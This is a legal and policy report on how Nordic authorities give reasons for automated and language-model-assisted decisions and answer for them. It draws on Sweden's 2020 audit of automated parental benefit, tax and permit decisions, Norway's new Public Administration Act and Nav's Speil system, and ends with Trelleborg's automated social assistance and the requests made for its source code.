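# Reasons and responsibility in automated public decisions in the Nordic countries

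## How Nordic authorities make decisions, give reasons and answer for them

Administrative law governs how public authorities treat people and companies, including how an agency must handle an application, what it must tell the applicant, and where the applicant can turn if the answer seems wrong. Its central concept in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden is the administrative decision, a binding ruling by a public authority in the case of a named person or company, such as a refused benefit or a granted building permit. These decisions carry two long-standing duties: the authority must give the person its reasons, and a human being must answer for the outcome.

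Lawmakers framed both duties for officials who read files and signed letters, but computers entered the work early. Magnusson Sjöberg, in *The Swedish Administrative Procedure Act and Digitalisation*, dates the first case-handling systems to the end of the 1960s. Mäenpää and Fenger, in *Public Administration and Good Governance*, describe two arrangements that are spreading in the region. In the first, fully automated decision-making, a computer settles the case without an official examining it, as happens with simpler tax matters. In the second, decision support, the system gives a caseworker checklists and suggestions for how to decide and what to write, which the caseworker should weigh before deciding. Authorities are still automating new kinds of cases. Blom (2026), in *Vil fjerne mennesker fra saksbehandlingen*, reported in October that Stavanger was the first municipality in Norway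 to automate building-permit cases. Officials have also begun to use language models, the technology behind chatbots, to summarise files and draft decisions.

The four countries share most principles but fall into two groups because Finland was part of Sweden until 1809 and Norway was once ruled from Copenhagen. In Sweden and Finland, as Mäenpää and Fenger explain, agencies decide individual cases independently. A ministry that disagrees with how an agency applies the law can issue general policy instructions or seek a change in the rules, but it cannot intervene in an individual case. In Denmark and Norway, a minister may, as a general rule, order a subordinate directorate to decide a case in a particular way.

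### One application, from filing to refusal

Suppose a woman in Sweden applies for a housing benefit with an income ceiling. The Administrative Procedure Act, published in the official statute series Svensk författningssamling as *Förvaltningslag* (2017), sets the general procedure. Special statutes take precedence where their rules differ, but this example does not cover them.

Her application must show who she is, what she wants and, unless it is obvious, which circumstances she relies on. If something is missing, the authority must first try to help her put it right. Under section 23, the authority must then ensure that the case is investigated as far as its nature requires, and if necessary ask her to clarify or add to what she sent in. She must supply what evidence she can. Suppose the authority fetches wage data from another agency, and the data put her income just above the ceiling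 because they include a one-off payment for last year's overtime.

Before the authority acts on that figure, section 25 requires it to show her all material that matters to the decision and give her a set time to respond, unless this is obviously unnecessary. Lawyers call this hearing the party, although it usually happens in writing. Other exceptions apply, for instance when an important public or private interest requires an immediate decision. In this case, the hearing lets her explain the overtime payment before any refusal.

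Norway's new Public Administration Act, which takes effect in 2027, handles advance notice slightly differently. Under the text parliament passed in June 2025, Stortinget's *Lovvedtak 119* (2025), applicants get no separate advance notice of a decision, since they already know one is coming. But the authority must still show them any information about them that it receives from elsewhere, with some exceptions.

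### Who or what decides

Section 28 of the Swedish Act allows one official to make a decision alone, several officials to make it jointly, or the authority to make it automatically. Magnusson Sjöberg describes this as the Act's only substantive provision aimed at digital administration. It gives authorities express support for automated decisions but leaves much open, including how to treat automation that relies on artificial intelligence. The section does not distinguish between techniques or between easy and hard cases. The authority must still follow the rest of the Act, so an automated refusal needs the same investigation, hearing and reasons as one made by an official.

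Section 31, on the record of a decision, is harder to apply to automated decisions. For every written decision, the authority must keep a document that shows the date, the content, who decided, who presented the case, and who else took part in the final handling without deciding. Magnusson Sjöberg concludes that an authority plainly cannot meet these requirements when a computer decides. The government addressed this problem in the explanatory memorandum, where it said that for an entirely automated decision the authority need only record the details that apply. A Swedish authority can therefore lawfully issue a refusal without a named decision-maker, but this does not excuse it from explaining the refusal.

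In language-model-assisted casework, an official uses a language model to search, summarise, assess or draft, and then signs the decision. Formally, this is a decision by one official alone, the first alternative in section 28. The record names the official, and none of the items listed in section 31 would show that a language model wrote the draft.

That name matters because it identifies the responsible official, who is legally accountable for the decision and can be disciplined or prosecuted for it. Finland spreads the responsibility more widely. Mäenpää and Fenger write that one Finnish official usually prepares a report with the facts, the applicable law and a proposed outcome, and a second official or a board decides based on it. The official who prepared the report is fully responsible for the facts and the proposal, and also shares responsibility for a different outcome unless they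 recorded a dissent. Norway's new Act requires the notice to the party to name both the caseworker and the person responsible for the decision, unless there are weighty reasons not to.

### What the reasons must contain

The duty to give reasons requires an authority to state which rules it applied and which facts and considerations decided the case. In Sweden, section 32 requires every decision that can be assumed to affect someone's situation in a more than insignificant way to include an explanation that makes the outcome clear, with the provisions applied and the decisive circumstances. Telling the housing applicant only that her income is too high would not help her much. She needs to know which provision sets the ceiling, what income figure the authority used, and that this figure included the overtime payment.

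Norway's new Act has a fuller list of what reasons must contain. They must explain the outcome to the party and state the facts that mattered, the rules and, where necessary, the content of those rules. They must also state the considerations to which the authority gave particular weight. This last requirement concerns discretion, the room the law leaves for judging the individual case. A fixed income ceiling leaves little discretion, while a rule that allows an exception for hardship leaves a lot. An applicant refused such an exception could not learn from the provision and the facts alone why her hardship was insufficient. The Swedish section does not list considerations separately, so an authority has to include them under the requirement for a clear explanation.

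The common Nordic minimum, which Mäenpää and Fenger state in general terms, applies in Denmark and Finland. If a decision harms a party or grants less than the party applied for, the authority must at least indicate the principal facts and evidence and the provisions it applied. Finland's constitution guarantees the right to a decision with stated grounds, while the other three countries protect this right through ordinary legislation.

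The main exception within that minimum is for decisions that give people what they asked for, since they seldom need an explanation. Under Norway's new Act, an authority may grant an application without giving reasons at the time if it has no ground to think that any party will be dissatisfied. A party can still demand reasons within the time limit for complaints. The Swedish Act has no separate exception for granted applications, so an authority that leaves out the reasons has to be able to say that they are obviously unnecessary. This is easy when one person applies and gets everything, but much harder when a permit for one neighbour takes away another's view.

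Swedish authorities may also omit reasons, wholly or partly, in appointments to public posts, in urgent cases, where national security or someone's private circumstances make it necessary, and in certain decisions to issue regulations. In all but the last case, the authority should if possible give reasons afterwards to a person who asks and needs them to protect their rights. None of the exceptions mentions automation or a heavy caseload.

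Some decisions by Swedish municipalities can be appealed only through a special procedure in which a court examines whether the decision was lawful. Section 2 exempts these decisions from most of the Act's procedural rules, including section 28 on automated decisions and section 32 on reasons. The first step with any municipal decision is therefore to establish which kind of appeal applies.

### What reasons are for

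After deciding, the authority must notify the applicant of the full content of the decision as soon as possible and tell her how to appeal. She then has three weeks from the day she receives the decision to do so. Without the reasons, she can only say that she disagrees. If she can see that the overtime payment pushed her over the ceiling, she can judge whether the refusal is correct and either accept it or argue that the payment belongs to another year.

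Swedish law uses the same test for whether a decision can be appealed at all (section 41) and whether it needs reasons (section 32). A decision meets the test if it can be assumed to affect someone's situation in a more than insignificant way. The European Court of Human Rights has also held that, in some types of case, an authority must hear a party before making an adverse decision and state its reasons, though Mäenpää and Fenger add that these demands have not gone beyond what Nordic legislation already contained.

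The appeal goes first to the authority that made the decision, which checks whether it arrived in time. The authority must also change the decision if it finds it obviously wrong in an important respect and can correct it quickly, simply and without harm to any party. Otherwise it forwards the file to the court. The reasons given for the decision determine what the court can examine, namely the rule, the facts and how the authority applied the rule to the facts. Having to give reasons also disciplines officials before they decide, because when they write down the decisive facts they may discover that there are none.

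Swedish officials can also be prosecuted for official misconduct under the Penal Code. The Supreme Administrative Court of Sweden describes the offence in *New elements in the organisation and functioning of the Public Administration* (2026) when discussing private persons who perform public tasks, but the rule applies generally. Liability extends beyond the decision itself to steps with a "natural and close connection" to the exercise of public authority, provided that they matter to how someone finally exercises it. On that reading, careless preparation of a case could count, and presumably so could careless reliance on somebody else's preparation. The court adds that the provision is not applied particularly often. When a prosecutor or an employer does look into a case, the written reasons are among the best evidence of what the official knew and considered decisive.

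In Finland, a person who has suffered loss through an official's unlawful act may demand that the official be punished, and may claim compensation from the official or the authority. In Denmark, according to Mäenpää and Fenger, the claim goes to the authority, which alone decides whether to pursue the official.

### Norway's new Public Administration Act

Norway is the only one of the four about to replace its general statute, and the new one covers automation in much more detail than section 28 does. Parliament finished the new Act's second reading on 16 June 2025. The English version, the Ministry of Justice and Public Security's *Act on the Procedures in Public Administration* (2025), was marked "not in force" and left the starting date to the King, in practice the government. Pedersen (2026), in *Ny forvaltningslov*, slides from a county governor's meeting with municipalities in May,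 gives 2027 as the starting year and describes the Act as keeping the main features of the present law. The Act of 1967 applies until then.

Section 11 of the new Norwegian Act lets authorities automate casework, including the decision itself, as long as they meet every requirement that would otherwise apply. An authority may not automate a decision if the legal basis for that decision rules out automation, as it could where a statute presupposes individual judgement. It also needs specific legal authority for decisions under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects for a person.

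Section 12 adds safeguards for such decisions. The authority must prevent and correct errors in the data, avoid unjustified differences in treatment, and use suitable mathematical and statistical methods, especially when it profiles people. The person has a right to an explanation and to a manual check of the decision, and the authority must tell her about these rights no later than in the notice. The government may restrict these two rights by regulation, but only if weighty reasons make it necessary.

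Section 13 obliges an authority to document the legal content of its automated casework systems and to publish the documentation unless special considerations weigh against it. Sweden's 2017 Act has no equivalent provision, but a government inquiry chaired by Magnusson Sjöberg proposed a related duty in 2018, under which authorities would provide information on how they use algorithms that affect outcomes. Finland put its rules on automated decisions in a separate chapter 8 b of its Administrative Procedure Act. Eduskunta's *Riksdagens svar RSv 303/2022 rd* contains the chapter's text.

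Two less prominent Norwegian provisions may matter for language models, although neither mentions them. Section 21 allows an authority to use experts, consultants and the like to prepare a case, but the authority must assess the case independently before it decides. It is an open question whether "the like" includes software, but the reasoning behind the rule seems to apply to it. Section 47 generally allows an authority to withhold its internal working documents from the party, except for decisive facts that she cannot find elsewhere in the file, and summaries of such facts. A machine-made summary on file could fall within that exception.

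### Who can overturn or criticise a decision

In Sweden the housing applicant's appeal goes to a general administrative court. If she loses there, she needs leave to appeal to the administrative court of appeal. Finland also has separate administrative courts. In both countries these courts must actively direct the proceedings and obtain evidence on their own initiative, which helps a person who has no lawyer and does not know what went wrong. They can uphold a decision, annul it, amend part of it or send it back to the authority. When reviewing legality, they also check whether the authority used its discretion in line with principles such as equality and proportionality, but they do not judge whether the decision was wise or expedient.

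Danish and Norwegian applicants sue in the ordinary courts, under the normal rules of civil procedure. Mäenpää and Fenger point out that under these rules the court does not examine on its own initiative whether the authority broke the principle of equality or a procedural guarantee, so the applicant has to raise the issue. She therefore depends more on what the authority has told her, and a thin or misleading statement of reasons does more damage than it would before a court that investigates for itself.

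Most people in Denmark and Norway turn first to an administrative appeal, which reduces the difference. Denmark has a wide range of appeal bodies, generally independent of the ministries. Typically, a judge chairs a panel of specialists and representatives of interest groups. In Norway, complaints go to the next higher authority or to a complaints board. Complaints about municipal decisions usually go to the municipal council or one of its committees, unless a statute assigns them to a state body. Under the new Act, the appeal body may examine every aspect of the case, consider new circumstances, and raise points the complainant missed.

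A parliamentary ombudsman is appointed by parliament to examine complaints against authorities, and can criticise them but not change their decisions. Anyone may complain, about discourtesy and delay as well as illegality, and the ombudsman may also open an inquiry without a complaint. This power is important for automated systems because the ombudsman can ask an agency how it handles a whole category of cases, while a court sees only the refusal that was appealed. Sweden and Finland also have a Chancellor of Justice with a similar general task, and their ombudsmen can prosecute officials.

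National audit offices examine whether an agency runs a scheme lawfully and effectively and report their findings, but they cannot award anyone a benefit. Data protection authorities supervise how agencies handle personal data. They can demand information and order an agency to change or stop the processing. Such an order may shut down a system without settling whether any particular applicant should have received the benefit.

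These bodies, journalists and researchers all benefit from public access to documents, which is the right of anyone to read documents held by authorities unless a secrecy rule applies. In Sweden and Finland the principle goes back to an act of 1766 and has constitutional rank, while in Denmark and Norway it is set out in ordinary statutes. In all four countries, secrecy needs an express basis in law, and if only part of a document is secret, the authority must release the rest where it can. Public access allows people with no case before the agency to ask how its system works. The housing applicant, as a party, also has a separate right under section 10 of the Swedish Act to see the material in her own case.

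### Three kinds of system and the traces they leave

When an outsider or a court asks how a decision was made, the answer they get depends on the kind of system. In rule-based automation, software applies conditions that people wrote in advance and gives the same result for the same input. A program for the housing benefit would check residence, add up income and refuse the benefit if the total exceeds the ceiling. It can log each condition with the value it used, and because each condition corresponds to a legal provision, the log is already close to a statement of reasons.

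The difficulty starts when the code is written, because someone has to decide whether, for example, "income" includes a one-off payment for last year's overtime. That decision is a legal interpretation that binds every later applicant, but the log of an individual case will not show that there was a choice. Kristiansen (2026), in *Kan være uklart hvilke juridiske tolkninger Navs koding av regelverket bygger på*, reported in September on research from the university OsloMet about Nav, the Norwegian welfare agency, which found that it can be unclear which interpretations of the law the agency's coded rules rest on. Section 13 of Norway's new Act addresses this gap, provided that agencies document their interpretations as well as the provisions.

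Statistical profiling means scoring a person by patterns found in data about earlier cases. Developers take past cases with known outcomes, for example benefit claims that investigators later found to be wrong. A program adjusts the weight of each attribute, such as household size or number of earlier claims, until the scores separate the wrong claims from the correct ones as well as possible. The agency uses the resulting formula to score new applicants. If it has saved the input values and the model version, a specialist can repeat the calculation and, if the model is simple, identify which attributes raised the score.

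But the weights reflect correlations in past cases. No provision makes household size a sign of fraud, so the score alone cannot supply the rule and the decisive facts that section 32 requires. Agencies can also use such scores to choose whom to investigate before they make any decision, and the applicant may never receive reasons for that choice. Magnusson Sjöberg sees the use of machine learning for this selection as a challenge to foreseeability, equal treatment and transparency.

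A language model calculates how probable each possible next word or piece of a word is, given the text so far, selects one, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Its developers set the numbers used in these calculations by training the model on very large amounts of writing. Given a case file and an instruction, the model can produce a summary, an assessment or a finished draft with reasons. The selection usually involves some chance, so the same file can produce different drafts, and a new version of the model may also change the result.

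The record contains only what the authority decides to keep, such as the instruction, the documents it supplied, the output and the model version. If it keeps only the signed decision, nobody can later tell what the model contributed. Even a complete log lacks the list of conditions tested one by one that a rule-based system can provide. The model writes the paragraph headed "reasons" in the same way as the rest of the draft, and that paragraph may or may not match what shaped the proposed outcome. A draft refusal for the housing applicant could cite the correct provision and income figure but fail to account for her letter explaining the overtime payment. The official who signs the decision will notice the omission only by reading the letter.

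## Rule-based decisions on parental benefit, tax and permits

In 2019, 13 Swedish state agencies made about 148 million decisions about people and companies, 121 million of them by computer without an official looking at the case. These figures come from *Automatiserat beslutsfattande i statsförvaltningen* (2020), an audit by the Swedish National Audit Office (Riksrevisionen), and are based partly on the agencies' own estimates. All 13 agencies used rule-based automation. Three also used artificial intelligence to sort incoming information or pick out cases for an official, but none used it to make decisions.

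The agencies automated at least 13 kinds of decision before 2000 and another 97 in the next twenty years. Until section 28 of the Administrative Procedure Act took effect in 2018, only six agencies had express permission to decide automatically, but others were already doing it.

### From register data to decision

A rule-based system can only test facts that arrive in a fixed format, so agencies prefer registers and online forms to letters. The Swedish Tax Agency collects as much as it can from employers, banks and other lenders, because their figures tend to be more accurate than those taxpayers supply. It enters these figures on the tax return before sending it to the taxpayer. If the taxpayer files online, the service blocks returns with missing entries or wrong sums. Paper returns have no such block, and the agency estimates that they contain five times as many formal errors.

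The system then checks the case against its coded conditions and issues the decision if all of them are met. Otherwise, the case goes to an official, who can either decide it or fix the problem and return it to the system, which repeats the checks and decides. For a learner's driving permit, the registers checked include the road traffic register and the police registers of suspects and offences. Any deviation, however slight, sends the application to an official. Comments that taxpayers write on their online returns also go to officials, after an algorithm has sorted them by subject.

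Manual handling may cover only part of a case. At all three agencies that the auditors studied closely, officials are supposed to carry out only the steps the system requires, not review the whole case.

### One claim for parental benefit

Försäkringskassan, the Swedish Social Insurance Agency, uses an automated system to process claims for parental benefit. The system checks whether applicants are covered by Swedish social insurance, what they earn, whether they are entitled to the benefit for the child in question, and whether they already receive another benefit for the same days. If it finds no problem, it grants the claim. In 2019, 99 percent of applicants applied online, and the system settled 56 percent of claims without an official's involvement, in 3.1 days on average.

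Suppose an applicant has just moved back from abroad and the system cannot establish whether he is insured. It sends that one question to an official, who answers it and returns the case. If she notices something else that looks wrong, she is instructed to leave it and trust the system to send the case back. This applies even to common errors that the system has no check for, because the agency weighed those risks when it set the system up. The instruction makes treatment more uniform, but Riksrevisionen warned that it could also let wrong decisions through. It also conflicts with the idea that the official is responsible for the case, since she may recognise an error but have no authority to act on it.

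The system decides a father's claim only if it can grant everything he asked for. An official makes all full and partial refusals, and also handles claims for days that both parents want to take at once. The average for all claims was 8.3 days, which implies roughly 15 days for those that an official handled.

None of these checks can show whether the father was at work on the days he claimed for. Försäkringskassan had known for several years that this was a major risk. In 2016 it examined 1,000 randomly chosen claims and found errors in ten percent of them, affecting two percent of the days paid. Only some of these errors were honest mistakes.

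### The 2020 audit

The auditors wanted to know whether automation had made agencies more efficient without weakening legal safeguards. They surveyed the 13 agencies, interviewed 63 people, and read risk analyses, process descriptions and internal evaluations. They did not examine decision support or whether the agencies had legal authority to automate. The three kinds of decision they studied in detail differ greatly in volume.

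| Decision | Automated since | Decisions in 2019 | Fully automated | Fall in cost per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parental benefit | 2014 | 3.3 million | 56% | 27% since automation |
| Personal income tax | Probably the 1980s | 6.7 million | About 90%, counting sole traders | 35% since 2015 |
| Learner's permit | 2010 | 353,000 | 56% | 31% since 2011 |

The auditors could attribute the savings to automation only for parental benefit. Administrative costs for the benefit fell by 23 percent between 2013 and 2019, and the number of officials by 19 percent, while the number of decisions grew. Försäkringskassan said the investment had paid for itself in about a year and a half, but could not produce documents to support this. The Tax Agency halved its costs for personal returns between 2012 and 2019, but it had automated those returns long before. It cut the costs partly by moving staff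 to company returns and partly by changing its internal accounting. For learner's permits, nobody had comparable figures from the years before 2010, when county boards did the work.

All but one of the 13 agencies had discovered wrong decisions in their automated processes. They named unintentional mistakes by applicants as the most common cause, followed by mistakes in handling the case or the IT system. The three agencies studied closely said that they had found no programming errors in the three processes. That is weak evidence, because they did so little to look for any:

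- Försäkringskassan removed automated decisions from its regular internal control after June 2020, planning targeted checks instead. It had not introduced them for parental benefit by October.
- The Tax Agency left out of its random sample all returns that taxpayers had approved without changes, which the system decides entirely on its own.
- The Transport Agency stopped sampling fully automated permits in 2018, on the ground that it had never found an error that way.

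All three agencies tested their software thoroughly and watched for unusual volumes. Such tests can show that a program meets its specification, but they will not reveal that the specification is based on a misreading of the law, or that a parent claiming benefit was at work.

Manual checks on risky cases were also weak. Six years after automating parental benefit, Försäkringskassan still had no permanent checks on random or high-risk claims. The Tax Agency did select risky returns, but it checked too few of them, officials skipped some assigned checks, and nobody regularly followed up the results. The agency's own analysts questioned whether its controls were credible.

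The auditors found it unclear who was responsible for automated tax decisions. At Försäkringskassan and the Transport Agency, the head of the relevant department was responsible for all decisions, automated or not. The Tax Agency's internal rules did not delegate responsibility for automated decisions, so the agency concluded that the director-general was responsible. In practice, nobody was in charge of the whole process. For reconsidered tax decisions, however, the law requires the notice to name the official who decided, and the agency said that this prevented it from automating some of them.

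### Recommendations and what followed

Riksrevisionen recommended that all three agencies check whether their automated decisions were correct. It also recommended that Försäkringskassan introduce risk-based checks and document its automated processing clearly. The Tax Agency was to review its manual checks and settle who was responsible. Riksrevisionen recommended that the Transport Agency consider more automation, since officials were still handling applicants with medical conditions that would never lead to a refusal. It asked the government to have the Agency for Digital Government produce guidance for all authorities.

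The government declined that last request. Konstitutionsutskottet's *Riksrevisionens rapport om automatiserat beslutsfattande i statsförvaltningen* (2021) records that the government thought agencies could largely develop their own processes and that the digital agency could best judge what support to give. But in January 2021 it instructed the digital agency to offer authorities legal support on digital matters. On control and documentation, the government noted that work was under way and promised to monitor it in its ordinary dealings with the agencies. Parliament's Committee on the Constitution accepted this in April 2021 and proposed no further action.

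Later evidence on the agencies is patchy. Försäkringskassan's *Rätt från början och en återbetalningsverksamhet i balans* (2026), a June report to the government, has a section on using information from employers to improve checks. Such information could expose claims for days when the parent was working. In its annual report for 2025, Försäkringskassan said that wider access to information had made it better able to decide correctly and detect abuse. Neither document shows whether anyone now regularly tests a sample of automated parental benefit decisions, which was the main recommendation.

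Nobody appears to have repeated the count of automated decisions across agencies, so 121 million in 2019 is still the best available figure. The number may well be higher now, because nearly all the agencies surveyed planned to automate more. In February 2026, Försäkringskassan summarised a report by the Swedish Social Insurance Inspectorate, which found that more steps could be automated, but that the design of the rules, a shortage of reliable digital information and the upkeep of old IT systems hindered this. The inspectorate saw a risk that politicians expected more automation than agencies could deliver.

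### Why another survey found only 15 agencies

Few Swedish public agencies reported using automated decision-making in a survey published in *Tracking algorithms in the social welfare system* (Kaun, 2020). Anne Kaun, a researcher at Södertörn University, used the right of public access to documents to ask all 321 agencies where they used it. Of the 213 that replied, 15 said they used it in some form.

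Kaun's result is consistent with the audit, because Kaun counted agencies and the auditors also counted decisions. In the audit, three agencies made 80 percent of the automated decisions. Kaun counted the Tax Agency as one agency, the same as an agency with a single automated process.

Agencies' answers also depend on how the question is worded. Kaun asked about automated decisions that are based on a person's data and directly affect that person. The question expressly included robotic process automation, which is software that operates existing programs much as an office worker would, for instance by copying figures from one to another. If this software prepares a case and an official then approves the outcome, agencies might differ on whether to report the decision as automated. The auditors excluded systems that only prepare material for an official, but made an exception for the Swedish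 Council for Higher Education, whose automated process prepares decisions that universities formally make.

Kaun concluded that the understanding of what counts as an algorithm in social welfare is unstable. Because 108 agencies did not answer, 15 is best read as the number of agencies that recognised that the question applied to their work.

### Automating approvals and leaving refusals to people

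Like Försäkringskassan, the Norwegian Directorate of Immigration lets a computer grant claims while an official handles refusals. Its case-handling system, Ada, makes favourable decisions in family reunification cases, according to Advokatforeningen's *Nye systemer, gamle prinsipper* (2025), the Norwegian Bar Association's annual address. A wrong refusal in these cases can keep a family apart, which is a good reason to have a person consider it first. Finland's statutory limit on automation depends instead on whether a case needs individual assessment.

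Automating only approvals makes the duty to give reasons much easier to meet. A parent who is granted every day of benefit requested needs to know the dates and the amount, which a standard text can state. The authority is often allowed to leave out the reasons altogether. Officials then have more time for refusals, which need individual reasons.

In practice the division is less clear. The Transport Agency's system issues no refusals on the merits, but it does dismiss incomplete applications, for instance when the eyesight certificate never arrived, which also leaves the applicant without a permit. An approval can also be partly unfavourable, if the system grants a benefit but calculates it too low. The recipient may not notice this, particularly if the letter presents the decision as favourable.

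Leaving refusals to officials does not guarantee a close look at the merits either. Försäkringskassan also compensates employers with high sick-pay costs, and the inspectorate's report *Ersättning för höga sjuklönekostnader* (2023) found that officials examined few of these cases by hand and refused most of those, usually because the employer had not answered a request for more information. The agency considered its method of selecting cases accurate, but this was hard to evaluate without random samples, and the same problem arises with its fraud scores.

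People whose cases need an official also wait longer, as the parental benefit figures show. Larsson and Haldar argue that automated services cannot deliver everything policymakers expect, and that governments must find ways to benefit from digitalisation without infringing people's right to equal and fair treatment.

### Who pays for a wrong approval

A wrong approval can harm the person who receives it. If the father was at work on some of the days he claimed for, Försäkringskassan may demand the money back after he has spent it. The agency then has to explain why a payment it approved without checking was wrong, so it has only postponed the work of giving reasons. According to its June 2026 report, repayment decisions rose in late 2025 and early 2026, mainly because it had hired more staff to make them. Some people may not know that they owe money. Försäkringskassan's *Handlingsplan rätt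 från början och en återbetalningsverksamhet i balans* reports that more than a quarter of the agency's repayment demands in 2025 were not formally served, the same share as the year before. These figures cover both manual and automated decisions, so they do not show how many debts began with an automated approval.

Taxpayers bear the cost of overpayments the agency never recovers, and recipients have little reason to appeal against being paid too much. Sweden has a public representative for social insurance, the allmänna ombudet, who can appeal decisions to the insured person's advantage or disadvantage. The representative appealed 103 decisions in 2025, only 16 to the person's disadvantage. Parental benefit was among the benefits appealed most often. With millions of parental benefit decisions a year, the representative can clarify the law through appeals on this scale but cannot find many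 of the wrong payments. Finding the rest depends on the agency's own checks, which the auditors found inadequate.

Third parties have the least protection, because an approval may affect them without their knowledge. If a driver conceals an illness in the health declaration, other road users bear part of the risk. A building permit may benefit only the builder. In family reunification, approval could harm the relative already living in Norway, for instance if they were forced into the marriage, which register data are unlikely to reveal. An authority that wants to automate approvals should therefore first ask whether anyone other than the applicant has an interest in the outcome. If so, it needs a way to hear them and may have to give them reasons.

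### Do rule-based decisions explain themselves?

Staff at the Transport Agency told the auditors that automated decisions were the most legally secure ones. This view has some basis, since every case goes through the same checks. Ten of the 13 agencies believed that equal treatment had improved, although none of the three studied closely had analysed whether it had. The program applies known conditions to known facts, but the reasons for a decision may still not be clear from the decision itself.

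Anyone reviewing a decision afterwards can see those conditions and facts only if the agency chose to store them. The Tax Agency can trace which data its rule-based system fetched, which checks a return went through and where the return got stuck, a record that would let an official reconstruct the reasons. Försäkringskassan's system for temporary parental benefit, a related benefit, was also rule-based but left no such record. When the agency's lawyers reviewed its automated decisions, they found very little material in the files, although the system had fetched a large amount of data before deciding, so they could not fully judge whether it had investigated the cases sufficiently.

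A complete log does not help the applicant if the decision letter contains only standard phrases. Nav, the Norwegian welfare agency, uses the system Speil to process two million applications for sickness benefit a year. In 2025 the Norwegian parliamentary ombudsman criticised the reasons in Nav's decisions as deficient and contrary to good administrative practice, according to Advokatforeningen. Some partly automated decisions also lacked the caseworker's name. A standard text can cite the right provision and still omit the income figure or date that decided the case. Agencies can fix this by having the program insert the decisive values, which is easiest with rule-based systems.

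A wrongly coded condition is harder to fix because the explanation may look sound. The ombudsman also found that Speil's calculations conflicted with the National Insurance Act, so Nav could pay people too much or too little. A letter setting out such a calculation step by step would accurately describe what the program did but misstate what the law required. The applicant is unlikely to notice the error unless the agency discloses how it has interpreted the statute.

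The ombudsman said that if Nav could not meet the requirements of the law, the law would have to change. The Bar Association was uneasy about that, and pointed to an earlier change in the rules on sickness benefit. People on sick leave could once stay outside the European Economic Area for "a limited period" and keep their benefit. The limit is now four weeks in any twelve months. A computer can apply the new rule and anyone can understand it. The reasons for a refusal are also clearer, partly because officials have less to consider. They can no longer accept a good reason for staying a twenty-ninth day.

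Wrong register data cause a different kind of error: the program applies the right rule to a false fact. If an employer reports too high a salary and the employee approves the pre-filled tax return without noticing, the system will tax income that does not exist. The decision can still cite the correct provision and show its arithmetic, and the return falls outside the Tax Agency's random sample because the taxpayer changed nothing. The employee is most likely to discover the mistake, so she needs to see the figure and its source. It also helps her to know that no official has looked at it. Six of the 13 agencies in the audit did not tell people that they automated decisions, some because no law required them to.

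Individual complaints can reveal coding errors, but only if somebody notices that they have the same cause. Nav could not measure how many of Speil's decisions people complained about, so it could not tell whether automated decisions drew more complaints than manual ones or turned out to be wrong more often. The Bar Association wants independent bodies to examine the systems as well as single cases, much as the authorities would test a self-driving car before allowing it on the road.

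## Trelleborg's automated social assistance

In early 2017 Trelleborg, a town of about 45,000 people in the far south of Sweden, became the first municipality in the country to let software decide applications for social assistance. Municipalities run this benefit, which is for people who cannot support themselves in any other way. It is harder to put into code than parental benefit. Under the Social Services Act that applied at the time, one part of the payment followed a national norm, which software can calculate. The other part covered reasonable personal expenses, and applicants had to do what they could to support themselves, including looking for work. Whether an expense is reasonable, or whether someone has looked hard enough for a job, depends on the applicant's circumstances.

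### What the robot read and when it stopped

Trelleborg used robotic process automation. The municipality filmed a caseworker at work and programmed software to repeat the steps, as Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen report in *Digital Discretion* (2022).

Applicants filled in an online form about their household's members, income, living arrangements, and expenses such as rent, medicine and childcare. The robot logged in to the municipality's case system as a caseworker would, copied the details from the form and put them in a spreadsheet for checking. *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden’s cities embrace automation of welfare*, an investigation by AlgorithmWatch, which studies automated decisions, reports that the robot compared the household's income and expenses with the previous month's. It also fetched tax, income and student loan data from a database that draws on seven agencies.

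People applying for the first time met a caseworker, who checked whether they had tried to find work and drew up an activity plan with them. They then had to reapply every month, and the robot decided only these repeat applications. It checked whether the applicant had an activity plan in operation, a yes-or-no question because the caseworker had already made the necessary judgments when writing the plan. If the household's situation had changed significantly since the previous month, the robot passed the case to a caseworker. On this basis, the municipality argued that every applicant received an individual assessment. This argument holds only if the changes that matter appear on the form or in the registers.

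At first, applicants did not have to prove their income or expenses. The municipality checked about one in ten applications at random. In May 2019, it began to require documents, such as a rental contract, with new applications.

The municipality reported that the robot did at least part of the work on 85 percent of digital applications and handled 30 percent entirely. Three quarters of applications were submitted online in 2017, so if that share held, the robot decided a little under a quarter of all applications.

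Försäkringskassan's system for parental benefit could only approve claims, but Trelleborg's robot could also refuse claims in whole or in part. A manager told Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen in October 2018 that refusals were much harder to program than approvals, since there were many possible grounds and the municipality had to justify each one clearly. The routine for refusals was still unfinished, and people handled the complicated ones.

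### From ten days to one

The best-known figure about Trelleborg, a fall in handling time from ten days to one, comes from the municipality's own account in the OECD's *New ways of providing social support through process automation*. The same account shows that the robot cannot have caused most of the fall, because every applicant already received a decision within one business day in 2016, the year before the robot started on social assistance.

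The municipality began with organisational changes in 2015, when it introduced the online application, streamlined the process and moved social assistance from social services to its labour market agency. With the robot, added later, decisions that could previously take two days took less than a minute, a municipal representative told AlgorithmWatch. Faster decisions matter to someone waiting for rent money, but another municipality could have copied most of the improvement without automating any decisions.

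Caseworkers elsewhere had a similar experience. Those in one small municipality that had introduced a simpler robot said in 2021 that the robot itself had made no difference. They had saved time mainly because they no longer asked every client for full documentation.

### The union asks for an explanation

In June 2018, Simon Vinge, chief economist at Akademikerförbundet SSR, a union that represents social workers, asked Trelleborg how the system worked and reached its decisions. He received a short film about the process but, in his view, no satisfactory answer. In September 2019 he complained to the parliamentary ombudsman about the delay and the lack of information. Trelleborg then sent him some screenshots and a flow chart.

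The union thought this was still not enough for a person without programming skills to understand the decisions. It asked for "meaningful information", a phrase from Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation. Trelleborg replied that it had handed over everything anyone had asked for. Vinge told AlgorithmWatch, "I still don't know which parameters lead to a declined application".

The dispute was partly about which right applied. The right of public access covers documents that an authority already has, and does not generally oblige it to write an explanation for an outsider. Article 15 entitles people to an explanation of certain automated decisions, but only if the authority processes their data. An applicant could have relied on it, but a union asking on behalf of the public had a weaker claim.

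In autumn 2020, more than a year after complaining to the ombudsman, SSR was still waiting for an answer. It is unclear whether the ombudsman ever ruled on how much Trelleborg had to explain.

### The journalist asks for the code

In autumn 2019, Fredrik Ramel, a journalist at Swedish public radio, asked Trelleborg for the source code, the program's instructions as programmers write them. Trelleborg refused, saying the code was not an official document. Ramel appealed, and the municipality then argued that the code was a trade secret.

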